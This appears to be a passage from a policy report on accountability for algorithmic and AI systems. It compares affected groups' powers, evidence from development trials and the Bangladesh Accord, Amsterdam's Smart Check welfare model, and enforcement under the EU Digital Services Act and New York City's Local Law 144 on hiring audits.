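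Conversations are harder to anonymise than trips. Some people in the chatbot study had also given their logs to journalists, so a reader might recognise them from the details of their delusions. A log may also describe a partner or child who never agreed to share anything. Consent to one use, such as research, shouldn't count as consent to another, such as a press campaign or a lawsuit. Asking again some months later would also be sensible, because someone who has just left hospital may agree to things they later regret.

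This work takes time and money. The Uber study took two years of work with drivers and organisers. The Institute for Strategic Dialogue used seven analysts to mark answers and, because Meta offered no comparable API, had to type 400 prompts into Meta's chatbot by hand. Dias reports that access to closed models through APIs can cost testers thousands of dollars. A shortage of skills also affects whose evidence is used. Moore and colleagues excluded eight logs because they weren't in English, so even a study built on users' own evidence left out some of the people developers' tests are most likely to miss.

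### What groups need from developers and regulators

Developers could make much of this easier. They could let users download whole conversations with dates and model versions, and give outside testers an interface with the same safeguards as the public product. Such an interface would have avoided the dispute between Anthropic and the election researchers. Developers could also publish the totals that groups lack. Moore and colleagues want companies to share anonymised data on harmful conversations with independent researchers and health authorities, including borderline cases that didn't end in reported harm. Developers will be reluctant because the data could help someone sue them, so regulators may have to require it.

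Regulators could supply a standard reporting form, merge duplicate reports and publish the results. Europe has a similar system for medicines, in which drug companies and national regulators submit reports to one database and the public can search them on a website, according to the European Medicines Agency. A version for AI would need to accept reports directly from users and their families.

Groups also need money that doesn't come from the company they are documenting. In Just Security, a founding member of the Oversight Board, which reviews Meta's decisions about online content, concedes that Meta is still the only contributor to the trust that funds the Board. She proposes a public interest fund that the whole industry would pay into. She also argues that people who contribute evidence deserve to know whether the company acted on the resulting recommendation and, if not, where and why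 it stalled. If a family learned that an engineer had read its conversation but couldn't reproduce the fault, it could send a better example, even without a vote on the outcome.

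## Does giving affected groups formal power improve outcomes?

Without formal power, even a group with good evidence depends on someone else to act on it. Formal power gives the group a legal or contractual right that the decision-maker has to respect. Researchers have tested the weaker kinds of power in several careful trials, mostly in public services in poorer countries, with mixed results. They have tested the stronger kinds far less, but the existing evidence is more encouraging.

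### From giving an opinion to blocking a decision

| Form of power | What the group can do | An example | How it can fail |
|---|---|---|---|
| Being consulted | Give an opinion before the decision | Amsterdam asked a council of benefit claimants about a fraud-detection model | The decision-maker ignores the opinion |
| Receiving information | See test results, documents or reasons | In the EU, someone refused a benefit can ask what part AI played | The group learns of a fault and can't do anything about it |
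| Filing complaints that must be answered | Force a reply by a deadline | EU national regulators can get one from the EU's AI Office, but members of the public can't | The reply says nothing useful |
| Sitting on the deciding body | Vote | Unions held half the company and union seats on the board that ran factory inspections in Bangladesh | The other members outvote the group |
| Blocking a decision | Stop it until the group agrees or an arbitrator rules | German works councils can do this with technology that monitors staff | A stalemate, or a veto of something useful |

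Suppose the maker of the companion chatbot plans an update. Consulting the families would mean asking what they think. A right to information would also require the company to show them how often the new version failed its crisis tests. A right to an answer would require it to explain, perhaps within 30 days, why it found those failures acceptable. A family representative with a seat on the committee that approves updates could vote against this one. A representative with the power to block updates could delay it until a verifier had repeated the tests.

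Each power is more useful when the group also has the weaker ones, since a representative who votes without seeing the test results is mostly guessing. This is why tripartism combines several of them. Most of the 2026 proposals for AI offer only the first two, information and consultation. A redacted audit report is information, and Anthropic's yearly review with input from civil society is consultation. The public incident reports in the FRONTIER Act don't give people a right to have complaints answered, since officials needn't review them.

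### What the EU AI Act gives people

The EU's AI Act goes further than American law, but it gives most of its powers to public bodies instead of to the people affected.

Article 27 of the EU AI Act requires some organisations to assess how a high-risk AI system might affect people's fundamental rights before they first use it. It applies to public bodies, companies that provide public services, and companies that use AI for credit scoring or for pricing life and health insurance. The assessment must identify which groups the system is likely to affect, what harm they risk and how they can complain, and the organisation must send the results to its regulator. The consolidated text in Osborne Clarke's *Amendments made to the AI Act by the Digital Omnibus on AI* (2026) contains no duty to consult those groups. The July 2026 amendment lets an organisation reuse parts of the separate assessment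 that EU privacy law already requires. This may help a little, because privacy law requires organisations to seek the views of the people concerned "where appropriate", though the organisation judges when that is.

Under the European Union's amendment to Article 77, public bodies that protect fundamental rights, such as equality bodies, must request documents through the market surveillance authority, the national regulator that enforces the Act. The regulator must then get the documents from the company where necessary, without undue delay. The amendment also extended the right to documents beyond the high-risk uses on the Act's list. If the documents don't settle whether a high-risk system broke the law, the equality body can ask for a technical test, and the regulator must organise one within a reasonable time. A claimants' group can't request a test itself, though it could try to persuade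 an equality body to request one. But a slow regulator can now hold up the equality body too, unless that body has separate legal powers to go straight to the company.

Article 85 lets anyone complain to the regulator if they have grounds to think that someone has broken the Act. The regulator must take the complaint "into account", but the article sets no deadline and doesn't require a reply. By contrast, if a national regulator asks the AI Office to look into a product that the Office supervises, the Office must say within four months whether it will act, and give its reasons if it won't. Extending that rule to complaints from recognised groups would be a small change, and would move the public up to the third form of power.

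The Office supervises most products whose maker also built the underlying model. If the invented company had trained its own model, the families' complaint would probably go to the Office, which may investigate but doesn't have to. Article 27 wouldn't help the families, because companion chatbots aren't on the high-risk list.

Article 27 is among the duties postponed to December 2027. Some claimants will wait longer, because benefits programs that public authorities are already using by then do not have to comply until August 2030, unless their design changes significantly before that.

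### Village roads in Indonesia

Olken (2007), in *Monitoring Corruption*, compared official audits with public participation in 608 villages on Java that were each about to surface a dirt road with sand, rocks and gravel. A typical grant was about $8,800. To measure theft, engineers dug samples out of the finished roads to estimate how much material had gone in, and the research team asked suppliers about prices and villagers about wages. They compared the estimated cost with what each village said it had spent, and on average 24% of the money was missing.

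Olken randomly chose 283 villages and told them before building started that government auditors would definitely come. The others faced about a 4% chance of an audit. In a separate random draw, about a third of the villages each received hundreds of invitations to the meetings where project officials accounted for the money. Another third received the invitations and an anonymous comment form. Villagers put the completed forms in a sealed box, and the comments were summarized at the meeting.

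The audits cut missing spending by about 8 percentage points, or roughly $700 on a typical grant. Almost 20% of spending was still missing in the audited villages, and officials there gave more of the project's jobs to their relatives. The invitations raised attendance by about 40%, but neither they nor the comment forms measurably reduced the total amount missing.

Villagers in every group already had a strong power on paper. The project paid out the money in three instalments, and the second and third needed the approval of an open village meeting. Only 30 to 50 of about 2,500 adults usually came, most of them from the village elite. The experiment added people to these meetings but did not compare villages that had this power with villages that lacked it, so its results don't show whether formal power helps, even though they seem to clearly favour inspectors. The 24% loss suggests that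 a veto does little if the people using it are close to those they are meant to check.

The invitations reduced missing wages but had no effect on missing materials, and materials made up about three quarters of spending. J-PAL's *Combating Corruption in Community Development in Indonesia*, a summary by a research network that runs randomised trials, explains that villagers often worked on the roads and wanted to be paid, whereas nobody gained much personally from checking materials. Something similar seems likely with AI. A claimant will fight a wrong refusal of their own benefit, and the Uber drivers cared a great deal about their hourly pay, but few people will spend their free time checking whether a model's training data are skewed. Paid verifiers are a better choice for faults that do very little harm to each person.

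The comment forms worked only when schools handed them out. When the village government distributed them, its leaders could steer the forms to their own supporters. A chatbot company that chose which users received a feedback form could do the same.

*Monitoring Corruption* (Gonzalez, Harvey and Tzachrista, 2020) reanalyzes Olken's experiment and finds that participation greatly reduced missing spending in villages that had no audit coming, but that the effect disappeared in villages that did. People may stop watching when they believe a professional is doing it for them. The analysis is a draft and compares smaller groups of villages than the original, so it needs confirming. If the result holds, adding a verifier to an active public group may achieve less than the sum of their separate effects.

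### Clinics in Uganda

The most hopeful result comes from a trial of citizen report cards in rural Uganda, reported in *Power to the People* (Björkman and Svensson, 2006). The project gathered figures on the service at each clinic, then held meetings where villagers and health workers discussed them and agreed on improvements. The version published in 2009 covered 50 clinics. A year after the project began, it found about a third fewer deaths among children under five where villagers had taken part, a larger reduction than most health programmes achieve.

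J-PAL describes two trials in this project, covering a total of 75 rural clinics. The second trial held similar meetings but didn't give villagers the figures on their clinic's performance, and it had little effect. This suggests fairly strongly that consultation needs information to work.

Raffler, Posner and Parkerson (2026), in *Can Citizen Pressure Be Induced to Improve Public Service Provision?*, modelled a larger trial on the first one, covering 187 health centres in 16 Ugandan districts and 7,288 households. Villagers learned about patients' rights and their local centre's record, then met the staff to agree on a "social contract" for how both sides would behave. Eight and twenty months later, treatment was slightly better and patients were slightly more satisfied, but the trial found no significant average effect on child deaths, other health outcomes or use of the centres. An earlier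 draft, *The Weakness of Bottom-Up Accountability* (Raffler, Posner and Parkerson 2019), reported on 376 centres and also found only a modest improvement in treatment.

Villagers in the later trial hardly increased their monitoring of staff or pressure on them. Raffler and colleagues think the small improvements came from the staff themselves, perhaps because they felt watched or had learned that their centre was doing badly.

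Raffler and colleagues attribute the large difference between the two trials to the state of health care in Uganda, which was much worse ten years earlier. Their own trial did reduce child deaths in the areas with the least development and the highest death rates. Across six similar health studies, effects also tended to be larger where health was poorer at the start. The explanation is plausible, but it relies partly on one group of areas, picked out after most other groups had shown no effect. Chance may also have played a part, since a trial with 50 clinics can easily overstate an effect. The later result seems a better guide to the likely effect of a new project.

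Neither trial gave villagers any power to enforce what they had agreed, so both are evidence about consultation and information. Health workers also couldn't fix some of the main complaints, such as missing drugs and too few staff. The trials give little reason to think that publishing a chatbot's failure rates will lead its users to organise. Publication might still make the company's staff more careful, as publishing information seems to have done with the health workers.

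### Garment factories in Bangladesh

The Rana Plaza building near Dhaka collapsed in April 2013 and killed more than 1,100 people, most of them garment workers. At least two of the factories inside had passed audits for Western buyers that didn't check whether the building was sound. Cracks had appeared the day before the collapse, but managers ordered people back to work, and the workers had no union strong enough to help them refuse.

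The following month, two international union federations and a group of clothing brands signed the Accord on Fire and Building Safety in Bangladesh. It eventually covered about 200 brands and 1,600 factories. Several of its features were unusual:

- Unions and companies had equal numbers of seats on the governing committee, and the International Labour Organization, a UN agency, supplied a neutral chair.
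- Independent engineers inspected the factories, and the Accord published their reports and each factory's repair plan.
- Brands had to help make sure that factories could afford the repairs, and had to stop buying from those that refused to make them.
- Unions could take a brand to binding arbitration if it broke the agreement.

The unions used the last power in 2016, when they brought two cases against brands at the Permanent Court of Arbitration in The Hague. Both ended in settlements, and in one the brand paid $2.3m, mostly for repairs.

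By 2018, factories had fixed more than 80% of the faults found in the first inspections, and the industry hasn't had a disaster on the scale of Rana Plaza since. But factories weren't assigned to the Accord at random, the government and a separate group of North American brands were also inspecting factories, and the industry was under international scrutiny, so we can't credit the union seats with all of the improvement. Still, the old audits had existed for years without producing comparable improvement, and the Accord changed who controlled the inspections, who saw the results and what happened to a brand that ignored them.

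The Accord reduced, but didn't remove, the payment problem that worries critics of AI verifiers. The brands paid for the inspections, but no single company controlled the money and the unions had half the votes.

Laura Boudreau tested a milder form of power in a randomised trial published in 2024. Bangladeshi law requires large factories to have safety committees of workers and managers, but many factories had ignored the law or set up committees that did little. Boudreau worked with 29 international clothing buyers, which enforced the rule at about half of 84 supplier factories, chosen at random. Compliance rose and safety improved slightly, with no sign of lower wages, employment or productivity. The gains were mostly in factories that were already well managed. The committees mainly inspected and advised, so a modest effect is unsurprising.

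In both cases the pressure came from buyers, who could take their orders elsewhere. Users of a free chatbot lack that leverage, and a company may hardly notice if a few hundred of them leave. Hospitals, schools and governments that buy AI systems have more of it, and could use their contracts to require published test results, seats for patients or parents, and binding arbitration without waiting for a new law.

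### Amsterdam's Smart Check

The best-documented AI case is in Amsterdam, where the city began designing a model called Smart Check in 2019 to decide which welfare applications its investigators should examine. MIT Technology Review, the investigative newsroom Lighthouse Reports and the Dutch newspaper Trouw obtained several versions of the model through a public records request. Their account appears in Pulitzer Center's *Inside Amsterdam's High-Stakes Experiment To Create Fair Welfare AI* (2025).

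Amsterdam had good reasons to try Smart Check. More than half of the city's investigations of applications found nothing wrong, and an investigation can delay money that someone badly needs. The city expected Smart Check to save €2.4m a year and keep up to 125 people a year out of debt collection. But a national fraud-detection algorithm had recently contributed to false accusations against nearly 35,000 parents, and the Dutch government resigned over it in 2021. Amsterdam therefore chose a type of model whose reasoning people can inspect. It trained the model on 3,400 past investigations and left out gender, nationality and age.

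In autumn 2021 officials presented the plan to the Participation Council, a 15-member advisory body of benefit recipients, advocates and others. The Council met with them twice more and secured changes, including using fewer variables and dropping age. But in March 2022 it wrote that the experiment affected citizens' fundamental rights and that the city should stop it. It also called the algorithm "disproportionate", because only about 3% of applications were fraudulent.

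That was a good statistical point. Suppose the city receives 1,000 applications, of which 30 are fraudulent, and a model catches 80% of the frauds while wrongly flagging 10% of honest applicants. It would flag 24 fraudsters and 97 honest people, so about four out of five people flagged would be innocent. The city could reply that Smart Check looked for serious errors of any kind, which are more common than fraud. The two sides were partly counting different things, and another meeting to go over the figures might have cleared that up.

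The Council had no power to stop the project, so the city carried on. The first tests, in May 2022, confirmed the Council's fears. The model was nearly twice as likely to wrongly flag applicants with a non-Western nationality as those with a Western one, and 14% more likely to wrongly flag men than women. The city also checked its human caseworkers, which organisations rarely do, and found that they were more likely to wrongly flag Dutch nationals and women.

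The team then changed the weight the model gave to different past cases until it wrongly flagged Dutch and non-Dutch applicants equally often. Internal tests also suggested it was 20% more accurate than caseworkers. Hans de Zwart, a digital rights advocate who advised the city informally, objected that balancing errors between two broad groups could leave unfairness within them, for example towards migrant women.

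In the pilot, which began in spring 2023, the model scored nearly 1,600 real applications while a caseworker reviewed each one separately. The model flagged more people than the caseworkers did and was no better at finding the applications that needed attention. The bias had also returned in the opposite direction, so the model now wrongly flagged Dutch nationals and women more often. The journalists found that it also wrongly flagged applicants with children more often, which the city hadn't checked.

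The pilot was too small to settle whether the model was biased. If half of the 1,600 applicants were women, and the model wrongly flagged 10% of them and 8% of the men, the gap would be 2 points with a standard error of about 1.4 points, which chance could easily produce. Paul de Koning, who managed the pilot, said the city could not "definitely" say that the model wasn't discriminating. The team wanted about another year. In November 2023 the city official in charge, Rutger Groot Wassink, ended the project instead, and later explained that a biased algorithm would have been very hard to justify. The city put the cost at about €500,000, plus €35,000 for the consulting firm Deloitte.

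If the Council had been able to veto the project in March 2022, the city would have saved 20 months and probably much of the money. But it might never have measured its caseworkers' bias, which is still there. Amsterdam went back to using caseworkers and has repeatedly postponed a promised report on human bias in the process. Anke van der Vliet of the Council says claimants had always known the old system was discriminatory.

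A veto only protects people from changes. The Council might have gained more from a right to demand tests of both the caseworkers and the model. It could also have had a temporary veto, under which the city couldn't start the pilot until it had answered the Council's objections and an independent verifier had checked the answers. Either power would have delayed the city by a few months but still left it free to try a model that worked.

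### Who speaks for the group, and who advises it?

Officials can reasonably doubt whether 15 people speak for about 35,000 welfare recipients. De Koning thought there was "too much emotion" in the Council for it ever to accept Smart Check. But the Council's views were probably close to those of other claimants. In a study of benefit recipients described in Max Planck Society's *Automatically disadvantaged*, even a hypothetical right of appeal raised trust in AI only slightly and didn't change people's basic rejection of it.

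Elections would give leaders a better claim to represent the group, though turnout may be low, as it was at the Indonesian meetings. A random survey is a useful supplement. Surveying 400 recipients would have measured support for the pilot to within about 5 percentage points, for a small fraction of the project's cost. Chatbot users would be harder to organise, because no public list of them exists and many wouldn't want to be on one. The company would have to send the ballots or survey invitations itself, and someone else would need to check that it had sent them to a fair sample.

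An industry-wide fund would make a group's leaders harder to capture, but the Accord's arrangement gave more protection. Its union representatives answered to their own members and didn't owe their positions to the brands, so a brand that wanted to influence them would have had to influence the unions too. A chatbot company could much more easily replace a family representative it had picked.

A group can help make decisions about technical work without doing that work itself. On the Accord's board, unions helped to decide what happened while engineers inspected the buildings. Lack of expertise is a more serious objection to giving a group control over the technical work, since Dias notes that even professionals can take several months or more to adapt tests to local conditions. But expertise didn't prevent the failure in Amsterdam. Deloitte and the city's data protection officer both approved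 the project, while the Council had spotted the problem of low fraud rates without building a model. De Zwart's letter shows what a technical adviser could have added, but de Zwart was advising the city. Giving the Council money to hire a similar adviser would have cost little compared with the pilot.

The hardest objection to answer is that consultation can be for show, because an organisation can hold meetings after it has already decided. The Participation Council at least saw the plan a year and a half before the pilot. Amsterdam's elected city council learned of it only in the month the pilot was due to start, and one of its members, Elisabeth IJmker, complained that officials were informing the council instead of asking it to vote.

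A duty to reply in writing, with reasons, makes this harder. It works best if the reply says what result would change the decision. Amsterdam could have told the Participation Council in 2022 that it would end the project if the model flagged more people than caseworkers did, or wrongly flagged one group noticeably more often than another. Claimants could then have held the city to that promise, and the city would have found it harder to ask for another year when the results came in.

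## What happened where several roles were written into law?

Amsterdam's claimants had an advisory role in one project. Two laws, the European Union's Digital Services Act and New York City's Local Law 144, go further and assign several oversight roles at once. The first governs online platforms, and the second covers software that helps employers choose whom to hire. Legislators did not write either law with frontier models in mind, but both have been in force long enough for outsiders to see which roles worked in practice.

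### How the Digital Services Act divides the work

The Digital Services Act (DSA) puts its heaviest duties on platforms and search engines that at least 10% of the EU's population, about 45 million people, use every month. The European Commission decides which services qualify. In August 2026 it added Reddit and Roblox as platforms and ChatGPT as a search engine, according to Peers (2026), in *Digital Services Act*, so the DSA now covers ChatGPT separately from the EU AI Act. The duties begin four months after a company receives notice, so ChatGPT's first risk assessment is due around the end of 2026.

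For these services, oversight runs in a yearly cycle:

1. Under Article 34, the company must assess the "systemic risks" of its service, which include illegal content and harm to elections, to children and to people's mental well-being. It must then take steps to reduce them.
2. Under Article 37, an independent auditor that the company hires and pays checks whether it has met its duties. The auditor's opinion is "positive", "positive with comments" or "negative". Anything short of positive must come with recommended fixes and a timetable, as *Auditing Recommender Systems* (2023) sets out.
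3. The Commission reads the reports and can demand more information, open an investigation and issue preliminary findings. If it confirms a breach, it can fine the company up to 6% of its worldwide yearly turnover. The company can avoid a fine by agreeing to binding commitments first.

Outsiders can submit evidence at any point. Article 40 gives researchers a right to data, and consumer groups and campaigners can complain to regulators. But Peers notes that judges haven't yet settled whether individuals can sue a large platform for breaking the Act.

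### What the first auditors checked

*Beyond the Checkbox* (Solarova, Mesarčík and colleagues, 2026) compared four reports from the first round of audits, which covered August 2023 to June 2024. The accounting firm EY audited YouTube, Facebook and Instagram, and its competitor KPMG audited TikTok. All four reports dealt with the same legal duties, so differences between them mostly reflect how the auditors worked.

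One duty is a ban on showing children advertisements based on profiling, which applies when the platform knows "with reasonable certainty" that the user is under 18. YouTube's auditors wrote that they had validated how the service separates minors from adults, but gave no method or error rate. Meta's auditors took "reasonable certainty" to mean the age the user had typed in. If 300 of a platform's 1,000 child users claimed to be adults when they signed up, an auditor using the typed-in age would find that the platform had protected the other 700 and would report no errors, although the 300 would still see profiled advertisements.

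KPMG was more open about what it couldn't establish. The Act requires platforms to let users change how the service recommends content to them, and KPMG said it lacked the evidence to tell whether TikTok's settings had worked throughout the year, because TikTok had changed its recommendation systems so often. KPMG also declined to reach a conclusion on the general duty to protect minors (a "disclaimer of opinion") because the Commission was already investigating. That reason is understandable, but it meant the audit reached no conclusion on a question the regulator thought serious enough to investigate.

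TikTok got negative conclusions where its auditor, KPMG, admitted such limits, while the other platforms got positive ones on evidence that Solarova and colleagues consider no stronger. KPMG audited only one of the platforms, so it is hard to say how much of the difference was due to the auditor and how much to TikTok. Still, a company choosing next year's auditor could easily conclude that it would do better with a less candid one.

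The methods come from financial auditing. Auditors inspect documents, interview managers, watch a process and sometimes repeat it themselves, all at one point in time. These methods suit a ledger better than a recommendation system that keeps retraining on new data. They can also leave auditors relying on what the platform says about itself. Solarova and colleagues cite an earlier study in which TikTok explained 34% of the videos it showed to certain accounts with the words "You commented on similar videos", although those accounts had never commented on anything. An auditor who checked only that an explanation appeared would have passed these false ones.

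Their remedy is to add what the first section called evaluations. An auditor would create accounts that behave like those of 14-year-olds, including some that claim to belong to adults, and record which advertisements they receive. They accept that confidential annexes may describe deeper testing than the public reports do, and that later rounds may have improved. But the Act gave auditors only a vague standard. It calls for "a reasonable level of assurance", as quoted in *Law and the Emerging Political Economy of Algorithmic Audits* (2024), and under the Commission's audit rules, evidence need only be relevant, sufficient and reliable.

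### How the Commission built its cases

By 3 December 2026 the Commission had issued preliminary findings of a breach in 20 cases and fined three companies, according to inSüdthüringen's *Soziale Medien*.

| Date | Company | Fine | Main findings |
|---|---|---|---|
| December 2025 | X, the social network | €120m | Misleading "verified" badges, a poor archive of advertisements, barriers to researchers |
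| May 2026 | Temu, an online marketplace | €200m | A poor assessment of the risk from illegal products |
| July 2026 | AliExpress, an online marketplace | €550m | A poor risk assessment and weak measures to reduce the risk |

Much of the evidence came from the Commission's own tests and from outside groups. X had begun to sell the blue badge that used to mean it had checked a user's identity. The Commission calculated that X's staff spent an average of 53 to 79 seconds on each application, according to Fabbri (2026), *What the EU's X Decision Reveals About How the DSA Is Enforced*. The Commission also used several packages of evidence from civil society organisations, according to Alaphilippe (2026), *The DSA Showed Teeth Against X*. Alaphilippe writes from one such organisation, EU DisinfoLab, so he has some interest in saying so, but the decision he describes is now public.

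The Temu case followed complaints from the European consumer organisation BEUC and 17 member states. The Commission then sent mystery shoppers to buy goods on the site. Summers (2026), in *EU fines Temu $232M for sales of illegal products*, reports that a "very high percentage" of the phone chargers they chose failed basic safety tests, and many of the baby toys contained illegal levels of chemicals or had parts that could choke a child. Temu had filed a risk assessment, but had not properly considered how its recommendations and paid influencers could spread such products.

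AliExpress relied on a single measure that did not show whether illegal listings were appearing or coming back, according to Mondaq's *DSA Risk Assessment Failures*. It also had not realistically compared the number of its moderators with their workload.

The Commission could therefore punish a company for assessing itself badly, without tracing a particular injury to a particular product. This seems to be the most useful feature of the Act for AI oversight. Suppose the maker of the invented companion chatbot were large enough for these rules to apply, and based its risk assessment on short scripted tests while its own complaint files showed failures after weeks of use. A regulator could fine it for the assessment alone.

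Temu called its fine disproportionate and said the decision concerned a 2024 assessment that no longer reflected its systems. Temu's complaint about the delay is fair, and the delay affects users as much as Temu. But in November 2026 the Commission preliminarily found that Temu's current protections were also inadequate. Lewis Silkin's *European Commission Preliminarily Finds Temu In Breach Of The Digital Services Act* (2026) cites as an example penalties that apply to individual shops, so a trader whose shop Temu closes can keep selling through another.

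Besides being fined, Temu had to submit an action plan, which the Commission accepted in October. Temu has four months to carry it out and must have an outside auditor check the result, according to Fakti's *EC: Temu does not adequately check the safety of goods*. An audit like this is more likely to be useful than the yearly one, because the auditor has a specific list of promises to check and the Commission is waiting for the findings.

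### Slow cases and an unpublished decision

The Commission's investigations of X and Temu each took about two years. It opened an investigation into Meta's handling of scam advertisements in April 2024 and issued preliminary findings on 3 December 2026, 31 months later. An AI company could release several generations of a model in that time. *Meta faces fines* (2026) reports that the Commission blames Meta for a poor risk assessment and weak tools for users to report such advertisements. Meta can still respond before any final decision.

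Critics regularly accuse the Commission of hesitating. It replies that its decisions must survive in court and that it wants better services, not fines for their own sake. Three days before the scam findings, it closed another case against Meta after the company promised to make illegal content easier to report. EUbusiness' *Brussels accepts Meta commitments to simplify reporting of illegal content* (2026) reports that the commitments also cover complaints systems on Facebook and Instagram. A settlement like this probably helps users sooner than a contested fine would, but other companies learn less from it about what the law requires.

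The Commission's secrecy is harder to defend. It announced the X fine in a press release but didn't publish the decision. EU DisinfoLab formally requested the decision in January 2026, and the public first saw it that month, when Republicans in the US House of Representatives released it. The Commission gave several reasons for withholding it, including that publication "could jeopardize the willingness of undertakings to cooperate". The investigators of the Hugging Face incident had a similar worry when they edited their report on OpenAI, but they had no legal power over the company, while the Commission can demand documents and fine companies that refuse.

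### Data that a company can't refuse to share

Article 40 requires platforms to let qualifying researchers collect data that is already public, such as posts and their view counts. Obstructing this access was one of X's three violations. The article also covers internal data, and the detailed rules for that part came into force on 29 October 2025.

A researcher applies to a national regulator, which checks that the researcher belongs to a research organisation, is independent of commercial interests, discloses their funding and can keep the data safe. The project must concern systemic risks in the EU. If the regulator approves, it sends the platform a formal request. The platform then has 15 days to ask for changes. It can do so only on the grounds that it doesn't have the data or that sharing it would seriously endanger security or trade secrets. The regulator decides whether to change the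 request.

METR has to negotiate for access with each developer, while a vetted researcher can rely on a regulator to require it. For ChatGPT, this access could provide totals that groups with saved conversations lack, such as how many conversations about suicide the service handles in a month. OpenAI might object that the Commission designated ChatGPT as a search engine and that these conversations aren't searches. A parents' group would usually need an academic partner to apply, so the right to access helps affected groups indirectly at best.

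### Ways around the European rules

Auditors look like the weakest of the four roles in the DSA. A platform trying to avoid scrutiny would benefit most from the Act's vague terms, because an auditor who accepts a definition that suits the platform can honestly report compliance.

Companies have achieved less by going to court. Zalando and Amazon lost challenges to their designation and have appealed, and the operator of the pornography site Stripchat lost in October 2026. Amazon won an order that delayed its duty to publish information about advertisers, but a higher court overturned the order.

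The cycle doesn't apply to small companies. If the invented chatbot had a million users, it would be far below the 45 million threshold, and only national regulators would enforce the lighter rules for smaller services. A companion chatbot that doesn't search the web or publish its users' posts might not count as a platform or a search engine, however many users it had.

### New York's audits of hiring software

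New York City's Local Law 144 has applied since July 2023 to employers that use an "automated employment decision tool." An independent auditor must have checked the tool for bias within the past year, and the employer must publish a summary of the results on its website and notify job applicants. The city's Department of Consumer and Worker Protection enforces the law, with penalties of $500 to $1,500 a day for each violation.

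The auditor calculates an impact ratio for each sex and each racial group. If a screening program passes 100 of 200 men and 70 of 200 women, the rates are 50% and 35%, and the women's ratio is 35/50, or 0.7. US officials have long treated a ratio below 0.8 as a sign of possible discrimination, a rule of thumb called the four-fifths rule. But Local Law 144 sets no minimum, so an employer can publish a ratio of 0.3 and keep using the software.

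The law covers a tool only if it replaces or "substantially assists" human judgement. Under the city's rules, that means the employer relies on the score alone, gives it more weight than any other factor, or lets it overrule other conclusions. If a recruiter gives the score 40% of the weight and the interview 60%, the law doesn't apply. A rival that uses the same program but reverses the weights needs an audit, though nobody outside either company can see which weights it uses.

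### 391 employers and 18 audits

In late 2023, 155 Cornell University students searched the websites of 391 employers as if they were looking for work, spending up to half an hour on each. *Null Compliance* (2024) reports that they and the research team found 18 audit reports and 13 notices to applicants. Only 11 employers had posted both.

The other 373 didn't necessarily break the law. Some didn't use such software, and others might have decided that the law didn't cover theirs or posted the audit somewhere hard to find. The study calls this "null compliance", because an outsider who finds no audit can't tell whether the employer is breaking the law. When the researchers wrote to the employers, 26 replied, and 23 of them said the law didn't apply to them. The sample leans towards companies that hire Cornell graduates, so the rate may be different for employers such as warehouses or restaurants.

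The published results looked good, with only nine of 386 impact ratios below 0.8. But auditors interviewed for a companion study, *Auditing Work* (2024), said that many tools on the market, perhaps most, fall below that threshold. Some auditors had clients who paid for an audit and then didn't publish it.

An employer has a financial reason not to publish a bad audit. Suppose an audit finds a ratio of 0.6. If the employer doesn't publish it, the penalty could be up to $547,500 a year, but with a 1% chance of being caught, the expected cost is about $5,500. Publishing it would give evidence to anyone who wants to sue for discrimination. If that led to a 5% chance of losing a $2m case, the expected cost would be $100,000. These probabilities are invented, but a cautious lawyer would probably reason the same way.

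### What the published audits left out

For *Auditing the Audits*, Gerchick, Encarnación and colleagues (2025) spent hundreds of hours collecting every audit they could find up to November 2024, and found 116 audits in 44 reports. Two of the six authors worked for the American Civil Liberties Union, a civil rights campaigning group, and the other four were at universities.

In this larger collection, 53% of audits contained at least one ratio below 0.8. That doesn't necessarily conflict with the earlier nine out of 386, since one audit can report dozens of ratios and a single low one puts it in the 53%. The 53% figure suggests that employers weren't hiding every bad result.

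Missing data was a bigger problem. In 83% of the audits, the race or sex of some applicants was unknown, and the auditors left those people out of the ratios. Suppose 200 of 400 white applicants advance (50%), and 45 of the 100 applicants who said they were Black do (45%). The ratio is 0.9. If another 50 applicants didn't state their race, and all were Black and rejected, the true rate for Black applicants would be 45 out of 150 (30%), and the ratio would be 0.6. Under this extreme assumption, 70% of the ratios that Gerchick and colleagues could check might really be below 0.8. If the missing applicants had the same racial mix as the others, the figure would be 28%.

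Some audits barely tested the software. The law allows "test data" when an employer has too little real data, and about one report in six used it. In some cases, the auditor generated random scores for imaginary applicants. Random scores will give every group similar results, regardless of how the software treats real applicants.

Gerchick and colleagues found a 2024 successor for only 13 of the 25 reports from 2023. Some employers posted the new audit at the old web address, which erased the earlier one, and the city kept no central collection. Still, publication gave outsiders something to check, and the team built a public list and dataset. One employer told the Cornell researchers that it had stopped using such tools for jobs in New York. It is unclear whether applicants benefited, because Amsterdam measured its caseworkers' bias but the New York law doesn't require anyone to measure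 the bias of the human recruiters who took over.

### Two complaints in two years

As of 2025, Gerchick and colleagues knew of no enforcement action under New York City's AI hiring law. In December 2025, the New York State Comptroller, the state's chief auditor, published a review of the city's enforcement up to June 2025. The review called enforcement "ineffective", according to DLA Piper's *Critical audit of NYC's AI hiring law signals increased risk for employers* (2026).

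The most detailed figures come from a company blog, *NYC Local Law 144 Enforcement Is Ramping Up in 2026*. The city checked the published audits of 32 companies and found one problem, but the comptroller's staff checked the same 32 and found at least 17 possible problems. The city had received only two complaints in two years. The comptroller's staff also made 12 test calls about the law to the city's helpline, and operators sent only three to the right place.

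Misdirected calls can't explain most of why there were so few complaints. If only a quarter of callers got through and none tried again, two recorded complaints would mean about eight attempts, in a city with millions of workers. More likely, applicants didn't know they had anything to complain about. They can't see the software, they don't know how much weight the employer gave its score, and even a missing audit isn't evidence of a violation.

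The city accepted most of the comptroller's recommendations, including staff training, written procedures and more reviews that don't wait for a complaint. DCI Consulting's *NY State Audits Local Law 144 Enforcement, NYC Promises Improvements* tells employers to expect stricter enforcement, though DCI sells bias audits and would benefit from it. WilmerHale's *Don't Try This in New York City* (2026) describes a department that is more aggressive in general under Commissioner Sam Levine, with more money and staff. These changes should help the city judge the audits that employers publish, but they don't alter the definition that lets an employer decide the law doesn't apply.

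Since January 2026, Illinois's human rights law has banned employers from using AI in ways that have a discriminatory effect and required them to tell employees when they use it. According to National Law Review's *States Take Aim at AI in Employment Decisions* (2026), draft rules would require notice whenever AI influences or facilitates a decision. An employer couldn't avoid this requirement by giving an AI score slightly less weight.

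### The two regimes compared

| | Digital Services Act | Local Law 144 |
|---|---|---|
| Who decides that the law applies | The European Commission | In practice, the employer |
| Weakest role | Auditors | The city department |
| What led to action | Outside complaints and evidence, followed up by the Commission | Almost nothing; the city waited for complaints |
| Easiest way to avoid scrutiny | Define vague duties conveniently, or stay small | Give the score less weight, or keep the audit private |
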